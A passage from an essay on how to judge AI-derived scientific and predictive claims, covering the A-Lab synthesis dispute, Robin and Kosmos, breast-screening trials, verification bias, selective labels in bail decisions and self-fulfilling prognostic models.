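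The 77% also depends on the assays being independent, meaning that a false target is no more likely to pass the second assay because it passed the first. Suppose that both assays use the same line of cells, in which some genes behave oddly. The second assay still passes only 475 of the 9,500 false targets, or 5%, but all 475 are among the 1,900 that passed the first. Then 320 real and 475 false targets pass both, and the share of real ones is 40%, down from 77%. If the second check is only another program reading the first assay's output in the same way, the share stays at 17%.

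### What a failed experiment shows

Failures are harder to interpret than this calculation suggests, because an experiment never tests one claim alone. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906. A prediction depends on the hypothesis and on many assumptions about the equipment, the materials and the conditions. If the predicted result doesn't appear, at least one of these is wrong, but logic alone isn't enough to tell which.

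*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that tries to make compounds listed as stable or nearly stable in databases of quantum-mechanical calculations. Software trained on published recipes proposes up to five ways of making each compound. Robots mix the powders, heat them, grind the product and measure it by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scattered by a crystal form a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Other software uses the pattern to estimate how much of the product is the target compound. If the estimate is less than half, another program chooses a new recipe.

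In 17 days the A-Lab tried 353 recipes and failed to make 17 of its 57 targets. Szymanski and colleagues blame slow reactions for 11 of these failures. One target failed because an ingredient evaporated, and another because the sample melted and set as a glass. A third was a compound that the calculations had already listed as less stable than its competitors. For the remaining three, they suspect that the calculations were wrong. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that the database wrongly describes as very unstable. So only a few of the failures counted against the prediction that the A-Lab was meant to test.

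Repeated failures can still be strong evidence against a prediction. Suppose that a prediction of stability has an 80% chance of being right, that a stable compound forms in 40% of attempts, and that an unstable one never forms. One failed attempt lowers the 80% to 71%, and five lower it to 24%. But this again assumes that the attempts are independent. If the furnace never gets hot enough, all five will fail for that reason, and together they provide little more evidence than one. The A-Lab's staff suspected something like this. They reground some failed samples by hand, heated them to higher temperatures, and reported that two more targets had formed.

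### The A-Lab's successes

The first version of the A-Lab paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues went through the published X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

Most of the dispute is about order. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements share a set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed salt. Real compounds are often disordered, but the databases contain only ordered structures because the standard calculations can't represent a position that is partly one element and partly another. According to Leeman and colleagues, about two thirds of the A-Lab's reported successes were probably known disordered compounds that the A-Lab had mistaken for the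 ordered versions in the database.

One of the compounds, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow, contains tin and antimony. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number of electrons, so the ordered and disordered versions of the compound give almost identical X-ray patterns. A pattern that matches the predicted ordered version is therefore about as likely if the compound is disordered, so the match doesn't help decide between them. The disordered version is the better guess because chemists had already reported it in the 1980s.

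Diffraction can sometimes tell the two apart. The ordered version of Mg₃NiO₄ should have a peak at an angle of about 21 degrees, and the A-Lab's sample had none. The team had nevertheless counted it as a success, after fitting the pattern with a disordered structure instead of the predicted one. (It was one of the two targets that the staff had rescued by hand.)

Leeman and colleagues examined 36 syntheses that the A-Lab's team had classed as successes, and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them. In 24 there was no evidence for the predicted order. In 18 the model fitted the measured pattern too badly to prove anything, in 8 the team had changed the structure to suit the data, and in 3 the compound was already in the standard database of known crystals. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that having to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs weakened their own analysis,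 and they don't claim that their alternative fits are definitive.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues have since corrected the A-Lab paper. In *Author Correction*, they say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. After analysing the remaining patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked this work. The paper now claims success on 36 of 57 targets.

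The correction and the criticism conflict less than they seem to. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it yields the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form, and many of those disordered forms are the known compounds that Leeman and colleagues identified. Peirce's rule helps separate two meanings of "new" by what we should expect to find. If a compound is new to science, a thorough literature search will find nothing like it, but if it is new to the platform, we can expect only that it will be missing from the training data. The A-Lab's results support the claim that most of its products were new to the platform. They give almost no support to the claim that made the paper famous, that the products were new to science. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a later review, still credits the A-Lab with "41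 new compounds".

### A loop that marks its own work

The A-Lab ran real experiments, so its conclusions had passed a test by action. The problem was how it determined the results. It could not directly observe whether it had made Mg₃NiO₄, so software had to interpret a pattern of peaks.

That interpretation wasn't independent of the prediction, because the same database supplied both the targets and the structures from which the software computed the patterns to look for. Since the database has no disordered structures, a target could be an ordered compound that doesn't exist, with a computed pattern that a known disordered compound would match. Two machine-learning models interpreted each measured pattern and an automated fitting program confirmed their interpretation, but all three used the same measurement, so their agreement wasn't independent evidence.

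Retrying until the software reports success makes this worse. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target on average. If its software wrongly detected the target in 5% of samples that didn't contain it, and the errors were independent, six such samples would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false success. A system that retries this way stops at the first reported success, whether true or false, and its own records can't be used to tell which it was.

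Leeman and colleagues recommend testing every claim of a new material against known alternatives. If someone heats three elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ, they should check whether a mixture of XY, XZ and YZ would explain the pattern just as well. People are known to be biased towards looking only for a match with the target, and the A-Lab's designers had in effect automated that bias. Leeman and colleagues also concluded in 2024 that software couldn't yet be relied on to do this kind of fitting unaided, though newer tools may have changed that.

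Another remedy is a second measurement whose errors can only have different causes from the first's. For example, some instruments can measure which elements a sample contains without depending on its crystal structure, though for a mixture they give only an average. *Generative design of inorganic materials (2026)* describes mobile robots that combine two different kinds of measurement before deciding what to do next. They use nuclear magnetic resonance, which probes atoms with magnetic fields, and a method that combines chromatography with weighing molecules. An error in one is unlikely to produce a matching error in the other.

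How much this matters depends on how much interpretation is needed to get from the measurement to the claim. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a robotic system called Rainbow that made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals in search of bright, pure colours. An instrument can measure brightness and colour almost directly, so a faulty theory of crystal structure would do little damage there. The same survey separates three claims that the A-Lab's early publicity combined: that a computer proposed a compound, that a robot carried out the synthesis, and that the product is the proposed compound. The A-Lab's record is strong evidence that a robot carried out the synthesis.

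### Thirty-four predictions in a furnace

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) provides a better test of such predictions, using 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large databases lists as stable or close to it. These databases rely on quantum-mechanical calculations, and AI has greatly increased the number of such predictions by proposing structures and reducing the computation needed to evaluate them. The team melted the elements together in an electric arc and measured each product by X-ray diffraction. Unlike the A-Lab's software, they fitted disordered as well as ordered models. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

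| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| The right composition in a different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Some other disordered crystal | 1 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something the team couldn't identify | 4 |

Of the six that formed as predicted, two were already known, and a third had a structure that chemists knew from a slightly different mixture of the same elements. That leaves three clear successes out of 34, or 9%. Another compound, YCoSi₃, formed a new structure, but not the predicted one.

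For GdPt₂Ge, one of the three successes, the experiment also tested two conflicting predictions. The team had chosen the compound from a database that predicted one structure, but it formed a different structure, which another database had predicted. An outcome like this is more informative than an ordinary success because confirming either prediction would refute the other.

The team chose arc melting because it is cheap and fast. Some of the 28 other targets might still form by slower methods, so not all of them count as refutations. But in ten cases the atoms took the general arrangement that the database predicted, except that two or more elements were mixed at random. Leeman and colleagues had found the same error in the A-Lab's results, and this experiment was designed to detect it.

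It was also partly predictable. A published model estimates from a compound's formula alone how likely it is to be disordered. The model gave nine of those ten compounds a probability above 50%, and gave none of the six that formed as predicted more than 20%. This comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the team had picked some of its targets for their low probability of disorder. A low probability didn't guarantee success either, since nine of the eleven mixtures had one. Still, a laboratory that used the model as a filter would waste fewer experiments.

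Success rates in other experiments vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds and another that made none of 15. The successful team worked within a single family of compounds that chemists understand well. A researcher with a new prediction therefore faces the reliabilist's problem of choosing the right group of earlier cases to judge it by.

Novelty was hard to check, even for a careful team. The team had used the databases' own labels to screen out known compounds, but one database labeled a known compound "theoretical". They found the papers that reported three of their compounds only in a later, more thorough search. Making a compound in a furnace doesn't show whether it is new, and the literature search needed to check can miss earlier reports.

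### Robin and Kosmos

In biology, there is also a gap between the effect a laboratory can measure and the one patients care about. In 2025 the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse described Robin, a set of language-model agents that search the literature, propose experiments and analyse the results. Robin looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to engulf debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round. The search led to ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, which made cells of this type engulf more in the laboratory.

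People carried out the experiment, so Robin could not have remembered or made up the cells' response. The response is good evidence that ripasudil increases engulfing in these cells, but concluding from it that the drug would save anyone's sight would be what Li calls claim drift. If 80% of drugs that help patients and 20% of drugs that don't pass such a test, a candidate that had a 5% chance of helping patients would have a 17% chance after passing, as in the first assay above. Robin also interpreted the measurements, so the A-Lab's problem could recur, though measuring how much cells have engulfed requires less theory than identifying a crystal. Having a second laboratory repeat the experiment and analyse it separately would remove most of that worry, but only a trial in patients could show whether the drug saves sight.

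Later in 2025 Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, described Kosmos, an AI system that works mostly on existing data. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers, writes about 42,000 lines of analysis code and produces a report that cites code or a paper for each statement. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and judged 79.4% accurate.

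| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, combining results into an interpretation | 57.9% |

The synthesis figure comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. But the direction is what one would expect, because anyone can rerun the code or open the cited paper, whereas an interpretation goes beyond both. The interpretation is also the part a scientist is likely to act on. Scientists start new projects because of a report's interpretation of a correlation, rather than because the correlation was computed correctly.

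An audit like this checks statements against existing data and papers, so it can't replace an experiment. Edison Scientific also highlighted seven discoveries by Kosmos, three of which matched findings that human researchers had made but Kosmos had not read. These matches are good evidence that Kosmos can analyse data competently, but weaker evidence that the findings are true, because if both analyses used the same measurements, a contaminated sample would have distorted both. Both systems are from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer analytical mistakes, but better analysis of the same data wouldn't remove the contamination.

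### More hypotheses than anyone can test

AI has reduced the work of producing hypotheses much faster than the work of running experiments. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. *AI in Science* concludes that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

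These are scientists' own impressions, and the survey doesn't show whether the extra hypotheses are any good. A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, since someone with fifty good ideas and time to test ten is better off than someone with ten poor ones.

Robotic laboratories can shorten the queue, but the A-Lab's history suggests that they can move the bottleneck again, from running experiments to interpreting them. The A-Lab's experiments took 17 days, but the correction to the original paper came more than two years after publication.

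Better hypotheses would help more than faster robots. In the worked example, the laboratory ran 10,000 first assays and 2,300 second ones, and ended up with 320 real targets and 95 false ones. If 20% of the system's proposals were real instead of 5%, the laboratory could find the same 320 real targets with 2,500 first assays and 800 second ones, and would end up with only 20 false ones. If the system instead proposed four times as many targets and still only 5% were real, the queue would be four times as long. Developers can find out whether a system proposes better targets or just more of them only by testing a sample of its proposals. The sample should include some that look unpromising, since a laboratory that tests only the most promising ones learns little about the rest.

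## What if the outcome is late, seen only in some cases, or changed by the prediction?

A laboratory can choose which of an AI system's proposals to test, and it usually gets the results soon. Hospitals, courts and banks have less control over what they learn. A woman whose mammogram was reported as normal may find out only two years later that she had cancer. A court that jails a defendant never sees what he would have done if released. If doctors withhold treatment from a patient because a model predicts that she will die soon, she may die sooner as a result.

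### Waiting for missed cancers

Screening programmes count interval cancers, which appear between screenings, by comparing their records with a cancer registry. Houssami and Hunter reviewed studies from many countries in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (2017). Most programmes that screen every two years had between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screens, with more in the second year than in the first. In Ireland, the rate was 5.8 in the first year and 13.4 in the second. A study of that programme that stopped after 12 months would have missed 70% of the interval cancers and made the "normal" reports look much more reliable than they were.

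An interval cancer shows that "this woman will not develop a cancer before her next screening" was false, but not that anyone misread the scan. To find out whether someone did, radiologists review the earlier images. Houssami and Hunter found that they classify about 20–25% of interval cancers as missed. Most of the others were not visible at the time. These judgements are somewhat unreliable, because reviewers who know that a cancer appeared later are more likely to see signs of it. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and judged that 8 had been missed, 19 had left no sign on the earlier scan, and 19 had left faint signs that a careful reader might or might not have acted on.

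Waiting longer can also change whether a high score counts as a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* followed 116,495 Norwegian women through three screening rounds. In breasts where the third round found cancer, the software's average score was 19 in the first round, 31 in the second and 83 in the third. The average for the same women's other breast stayed below 10. So some high scores that looked like false alarms in the first round may have been early warnings. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* allowed for this by counting high-scoring women as free of cancer only after two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. But follow-up that long also picks up tumours that didn't exist on the day of the scan.

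Some studies hardly wait for later outcomes. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screens and reported that six had counted only the cancers found at screening. (The review is inconsistent here, because elsewhere it says eleven studies included interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.) A study that counts only cancers found at screening treats a "normal" report as correct even if the woman is diagnosed with cancer three months later.

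### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial that Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists could also see the places the software had marked as suspicious.

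| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 1.23 to 1.92 | 1.42 to 2.15 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, or from about 0.6 fewer to 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. The organisers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if the results ruled out a rise of 20% or more, and the results narrowly did so. The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers (p = 0.41), which would have been a stronger finding. Non-inferiority may still be enough for a health service short of radiologists, since Sossavi and colleagues report that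 the AI arm needed 44% fewer readings.

The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. If all 80 or so extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 80. Even the most favourable end of the confidence interval, a 35% fall, would mean only about 33 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden until a later screening, or would never have made anyone ill.

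Finding the first kind early may save lives. Doctors call finding the second kind overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment the woman didn't need. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, estimates of the rate of overdiagnosis range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. Finding either kind raises sensitivity equally, and two years of follow-up can't distinguish them.

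The MASAI trial used the interval cancer rate as a proxy for breast cancer deaths, which would take many more years to count. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". The trial tested software together with radiologists, and a radiologist read every scan, so it provides only indirect support for software like Vara's, which can report a scan as normal by itself.

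Even this follow-up took more than three years from the last woman's enrolment to publication, and a company may have replaced its software by then. A quicker way to test a new version is to run it on stored scans whose outcomes are known, as Bernstein and colleagues did with Mirai. But the stored outcomes depend on whom the radiologists recalled at the time. If the new version flags a tumour they missed, there will be no biopsy on file. Unless the tumour was found later, the study will count a correct warning as a false alarm.

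### When doctors check only some of the patients

This is an example of verification bias, the error that arises when the cases whose outcomes are checked don't represent all cases. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* that this bias is common in screening because the reference standard, such as a biopsy, is often too invasive or expensive to use on everyone, so doctors mostly use it on people who screen positive.

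Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and an AI system flags 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. Doctors biopsy everyone it flags but follow up only a tenth of the rest.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all checked | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 |
| Not flagged and checked | 2 | 81 |

The system's true sensitivity is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and its true specificity is 810 out of 900, or 90%. Someone who looked only at the checked patients would calculate a sensitivity of 80 out of 82, or 98%, and a specificity of 81 out of 171, or 47%. The system seems to miss almost nobody because the data leave out 18 of the 20 patients it missed. It seems to raise far too many false alarms because the data also leave out 729 of the 810 healthy people it correctly cleared.

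Whether we count everyone or only those who were checked, two other figures stay the same: 47% of the flagged patients are ill, and 98% of the patients not flagged are healthy. In this example, a patient could therefore rely on the uncorrected records to decide whether to believe "no illness found", but a hospital could not use them to find out how many ill patients the system misses.

In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a way to correct the bias. For each result the system can give, we take the share of checked patients who were ill and apply it to everyone with that result. Here 2 of the 83 unflagged patients who were checked were ill, so we estimate that 20 of all 830 unflagged patients were ill, which restores the true sensitivity of 80%. Weighting each checked patient by one divided by their chance of being checked gives the same answer. A flagged patient counts once and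 an unflagged one counts ten times, so the 2 ill unflagged patients become 20 and the 81 healthy ones become 810.

The correction can change the estimates substantially. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, applied several such methods to an old study of diaphanography, a test for breast cancer that shines light through the breast. Of 900 patients, only 88 had a biopsy. Among those 88, the test's sensitivity (the share of cancers it detected) was 79%, but the Begg and Greenes estimate for all 900 was 29%. Estimated specificity rose from 80% to 97%.

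### What the correction assumes

The method assumes that, among patients with the same result, those who were checked are as likely to be ill as those who were not. This holds if a random tenth are checked, but not if the patients checked are those who came back because they had found a lump. Suppose the 83 unflagged patients who returned included 10 of the 20 who were ill, because illness had given them symptoms. The method would then estimate that the system had missed 100 ill patients instead of 20 and had a sensitivity of 44%.

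The estimate can also depend on very few people. In the worked example, it depends on the 2 ill patients found among the 83. If the sample had happened to include only 1, the corrected sensitivity would have been 89%, and if it had included 4, it would have been 67%. For diaphanography, the corrected sensitivity was 29%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 45%.

Day and colleagues analysed an extreme case, a study in which 403 men had three screening tests for prostate cancer and any positive result led to a biopsy. Of the men who were negative on all three, 220 had no biopsy and one did, because a separate computer program had spotted something on his scan. The Begg and Greenes method uses that one man's result to estimate the results of the other 220. If his biopsy had found significant cancer, the method would have counted all 221 men as having it. The suspicious scan also made him unrepresentative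 of the others. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to check a random sample of people with negative results.

When only a few outcomes are missing, evaluators can work out the best and worst cases without making the assumption. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for eye damage in photographs of people with diabetes. The software caught all 25 patients known to have damage that needed a specialist, a sensitivity of 100%. But 15 patients it had cleared had no complete report from the ophthalmologist. If one of them had such damage, sensitivity would be 96%, and if three did, 89%. If all 15 did, it would be 63%, but that is very unlikely because none of the 780 cleared patients with a complete report did. In the worked example, by contrast, 747 patients were never checked,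 and sensitivity could be anything from 10% to 98%. That range is too wide to be useful, so someone has to make an assumption or check more people.

The problem affects new AI systems as well as old tests. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of ways to diagnose thyroid lumps, found that verification bias was the most frequent source of bias in the studies it covered. Laboratories generally examined tissue only from lumps that surgeons had removed, and the lumps that doctors left alone were probably more often harmless. The review concludes that AI models trained and tested on surgical patients probably look better than they would among all the patients who come in with lumps.

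### Defendants who stayed in jail

Sometimes the data contain outcomes only for people who received a certain decision, which researchers call the selective labels problem. When a judge refuses bail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have returned for trial, because the defendant is in custody. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that earlier bail decisions "censor" the outcomes that risk-assessment programs are meant to predict. Lenders have the same problem, because they can't observe whether an applicant they rejected would have defaulted. In other settings the missing outcome can be recovered with some effort, as when a doctor who doubts a negative result checks the patient again.

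The Begg and Greenes remedy often fails here because judges know things that aren't in the data. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) says judges probably base decisions partly on unrecorded information, which can badly bias an estimate of what would happen if courts followed an algorithm. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 100 whose families came to court, and 10 of them later fail to appear. Of the other 100, 40 would have failed to appear if released. A program that learns from the released defendants will estimate the risk for such a file at 10%, although the average for all 200 is 25%. Counting each released defendant twice, to stand in for the 100 in jail, leaves the estimate at 10%.

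Weighting also works only if every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people who are ineligible for bail have none. It suggests using the judges' decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. If judges consistently refuse bail in a certain kind of case, the program should assume that those defendants would have failed to appear. This makes sense if the judges are right, but if they all share a prejudice against some group, the program will learn the prejudice as fact, and no outcome in the data can contradict it. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) says that all methods of filling in such outcomes depend on unverifiable assumptions.

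Disagreement between judges is a better source of evidence. Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used this fact in a method called contraction. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the method and reports that by this measure algorithms did better than some judges.

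Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them fail to appear. A strict judge, with 1,000 similar defendants, releases 700, and 110 fail to appear. We then use the algorithm to choose 200 of the lenient judge's 900 whom it would have kept in jail. If 100 of those 200 had failed to appear, the remaining 700 include only 80 failures. That is 30 fewer than the strict judge had with the same number of releases, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

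The comparison assumes that the algorithm would also have jailed the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, because nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. It therefore can't show whether a court could safely release more people than its most lenient judge does, which may be what a reformer most wants to know. It also fails if the court clerk sends the harder cases to certain judges.

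Random checks need fewer assumptions. A lender that refuses 1,000 applicants could choose 50 of them at random and lend to them anyway. If 15 defaulted, the default rate among refused applicants would be around 30%, with a margin from about 18% to 45%. This estimate would hold even if the lender's staff had noticed things about the applicants that they didn't record. The lender would lose money on the 15 loans, but could reduce the loss by making the loans small. Courts can't do this so easily, because randomly releasing people whom a judge considers dangerous puts others at risk, and jailing people at random would be indefensible. The near-random assignment of judges provides some of the same information without an experiment.

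### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike in the cases so far, an AI system's conclusions often change the outcomes they predict. If a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, the bank's customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If a system predicts a flood and the city closes its barriers in time, the streets stay dry and the forecast looks wrong.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences the outcome it is about. They focused on what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its own predictions have changed. Suppose a lender charges riskier-looking borrowers more interest, and higher interest makes default more likely. For one group of borrowers, the actual default rate is 10% plus half the rate the model predicts. The model first predicts 10%, and 15% of the group defaults.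 The lender retrains it on that result, so it predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, both rates rise in smaller and smaller steps towards 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%.

At that point the model is perfectly calibrated for the group, and an auditor would find nothing wrong in its record. But the 20% forecast is true because the lender acts on it by charging these borrowers more. If the lender had charged them the same as people with no predicted risk, only 10% would have defaulted.

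### Accurate and harmful

In medicine this can lead to deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to limit it to the patients who are likely to live longest. A model trained on past records predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so under the new rule they get no radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond best to it.

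Suppose that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and that radiotherapy does nothing for the first group but raises six-month survival in the second from 20% to 40%.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 (treated) |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 (untreated) |
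| All patients: alive after six months | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and now they do much worse, so its discrimination has improved even though twenty more patients have died within six months. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than before.

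The example is invented, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that doctors do use such forecasts to withhold treatment. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment expected to be futile. Withholding treatment can be kind and correct, but doctors can't confirm that from the records, because patients who were wrongly denied treatment will also die early, as predicted.

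A model can also appear to get worse because doctors acted on its predictions. Suppose it sorts 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. Without treatment, 20% of the high-risk group and 5% of the low-risk group would have a heart attack. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts their rate to 10%. This prevents 100 heart attacks, but it also brings the two groups' rates closer together, so the model's AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.59. If a hospital withdrew the model because of this decline, the heart attack rate would rise again.

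Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyzed a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. They divided cases by that earlier policy and by whether the predicted event was good or bad. Using the model had harmed patients in half of the cases where the AUC rose and helped them in half of those where it fell. A change in AUC can therefore help show whether patients are better or worse off only if the reader also knows the earlier policy and what is being predicted.

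### Why calibration doesn't settle it

Checking calibration at least shows that something has changed. The radiotherapy model was trained on data in which 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived six months, but under the new rule only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in the same simplified setting, that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have been useful for deciding on treatment. If the outcomes still match the old predictions, either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect.

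So useful and harmful models should both lose their calibration. The heart-attack model was wrong afterwards because patients did better than it predicted, and the radiotherapy model because they did worse. In these examples, the direction of the error suggests whether the model helped or harmed patients, but other things can cause the same error. For example, survival might fall because the hospital had begun to admit sicker patients.

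The usual response to lost calibration is to retrain the model, but here retraining would make matters worse. Trained on the new records, the radiotherapy model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. It would be calibrated and would discriminate better than the original, and its lower prediction would seem an even stronger reason to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues complain that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI seems to focus mostly on predictive performance, which would not reveal this harm.

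### What a randomised trial measures instead

Comparing how patients fared before and after the hospital introduced the model could mislead, because other things, such as the drugs in use, may have changed over the same period. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns doctors or clinics to work with or without the model. Randomising clinics has an advantage over randomising patients, because a doctor who has seen the model's advice about some patients may apply it to others.

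Such a trial measures whether patients did better where doctors had the predictions, not whether the predictions came true. In the radiotherapy example, six-month survival would be 40% in the clinics with the model and 50% in those without it, so the trial would show the harm even though the model was more accurate in the clinics that used it. Similarly, MASAI compared what happened to women whose scans were read with and without AI, so nobody had to decide whether each of the software's scores was correct.

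A trial's result applies to the model together with the rule for acting on its predictions. If the hospital had used the same predictions but given radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 50% and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects. The predictions were as good as before, but the hospital had inferred that patients who would probably die soon wouldn't benefit from treatment, and the predictions were not evidence for that.

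A more useful conclusion would give a forecast for each option, such as "40% with radiotherapy, 20% without". Acting on that forecast doesn't make it false, and it answers the doctor's question. But it is a claim about cause and effect, so it needs evidence from similar patients who did and didn't get the treatment, preferably assigned at random. Once the hospital has stopped treating fast-growing tumours, its new records will contain no treated patients with such tumours, and retraining on those records can't reveal the mistake. The hospital would have to go back to older data, use results from elsewhere, or start treating some of these patients again.

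## What can be relied on when no outcome will settle the question?

The hospital that stopped giving radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours could still discover its mistake by treating some of those patients again. Other conclusions can't be checked this way, for several reasons that each call for a different substitute for the outcome. The outcome may be decades away, like the size of a country's public debt in 2075, or too rare to appear in any realistic test, like a reactor meltdown. The conclusion may already be right or wrong without anyone being able to tell which, as when an AI system writes a 500-page argument that no human can follow. Or there may be no correct answer, as when a manager asks which of two good candidates to hire.

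### Failures too rare to see

As with software tests, a record without failures only sets an upper limit on how often a system fails. If n trials produce no serious failure, the rate of serious failures is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 such trials, the rate could still be about 1%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure, all resembling real use.

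When a failure is too rare to measure directly, engineers often test the parts separately. For example, a system might fail only when two safeguards both break down, each of which does so once in 1,000 uses. If the breakdowns are independent, the system fails once in a million uses, and a few thousand trials of each safeguard are enough to check the two rates. But if the second safeguard breaks down in half of the cases where the first does, the system fails once in 2,000 uses, and testing the safeguards one at a time can't reveal this.

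Testers can also try to provoke the failure with chosen inputs instead of waiting for it to occur. If they succeed even once, they show that the failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. If they find nothing, the value of that result depends on how likely they were to find a failure that existed. They can estimate this by planting failures in the system and checking how many they find.

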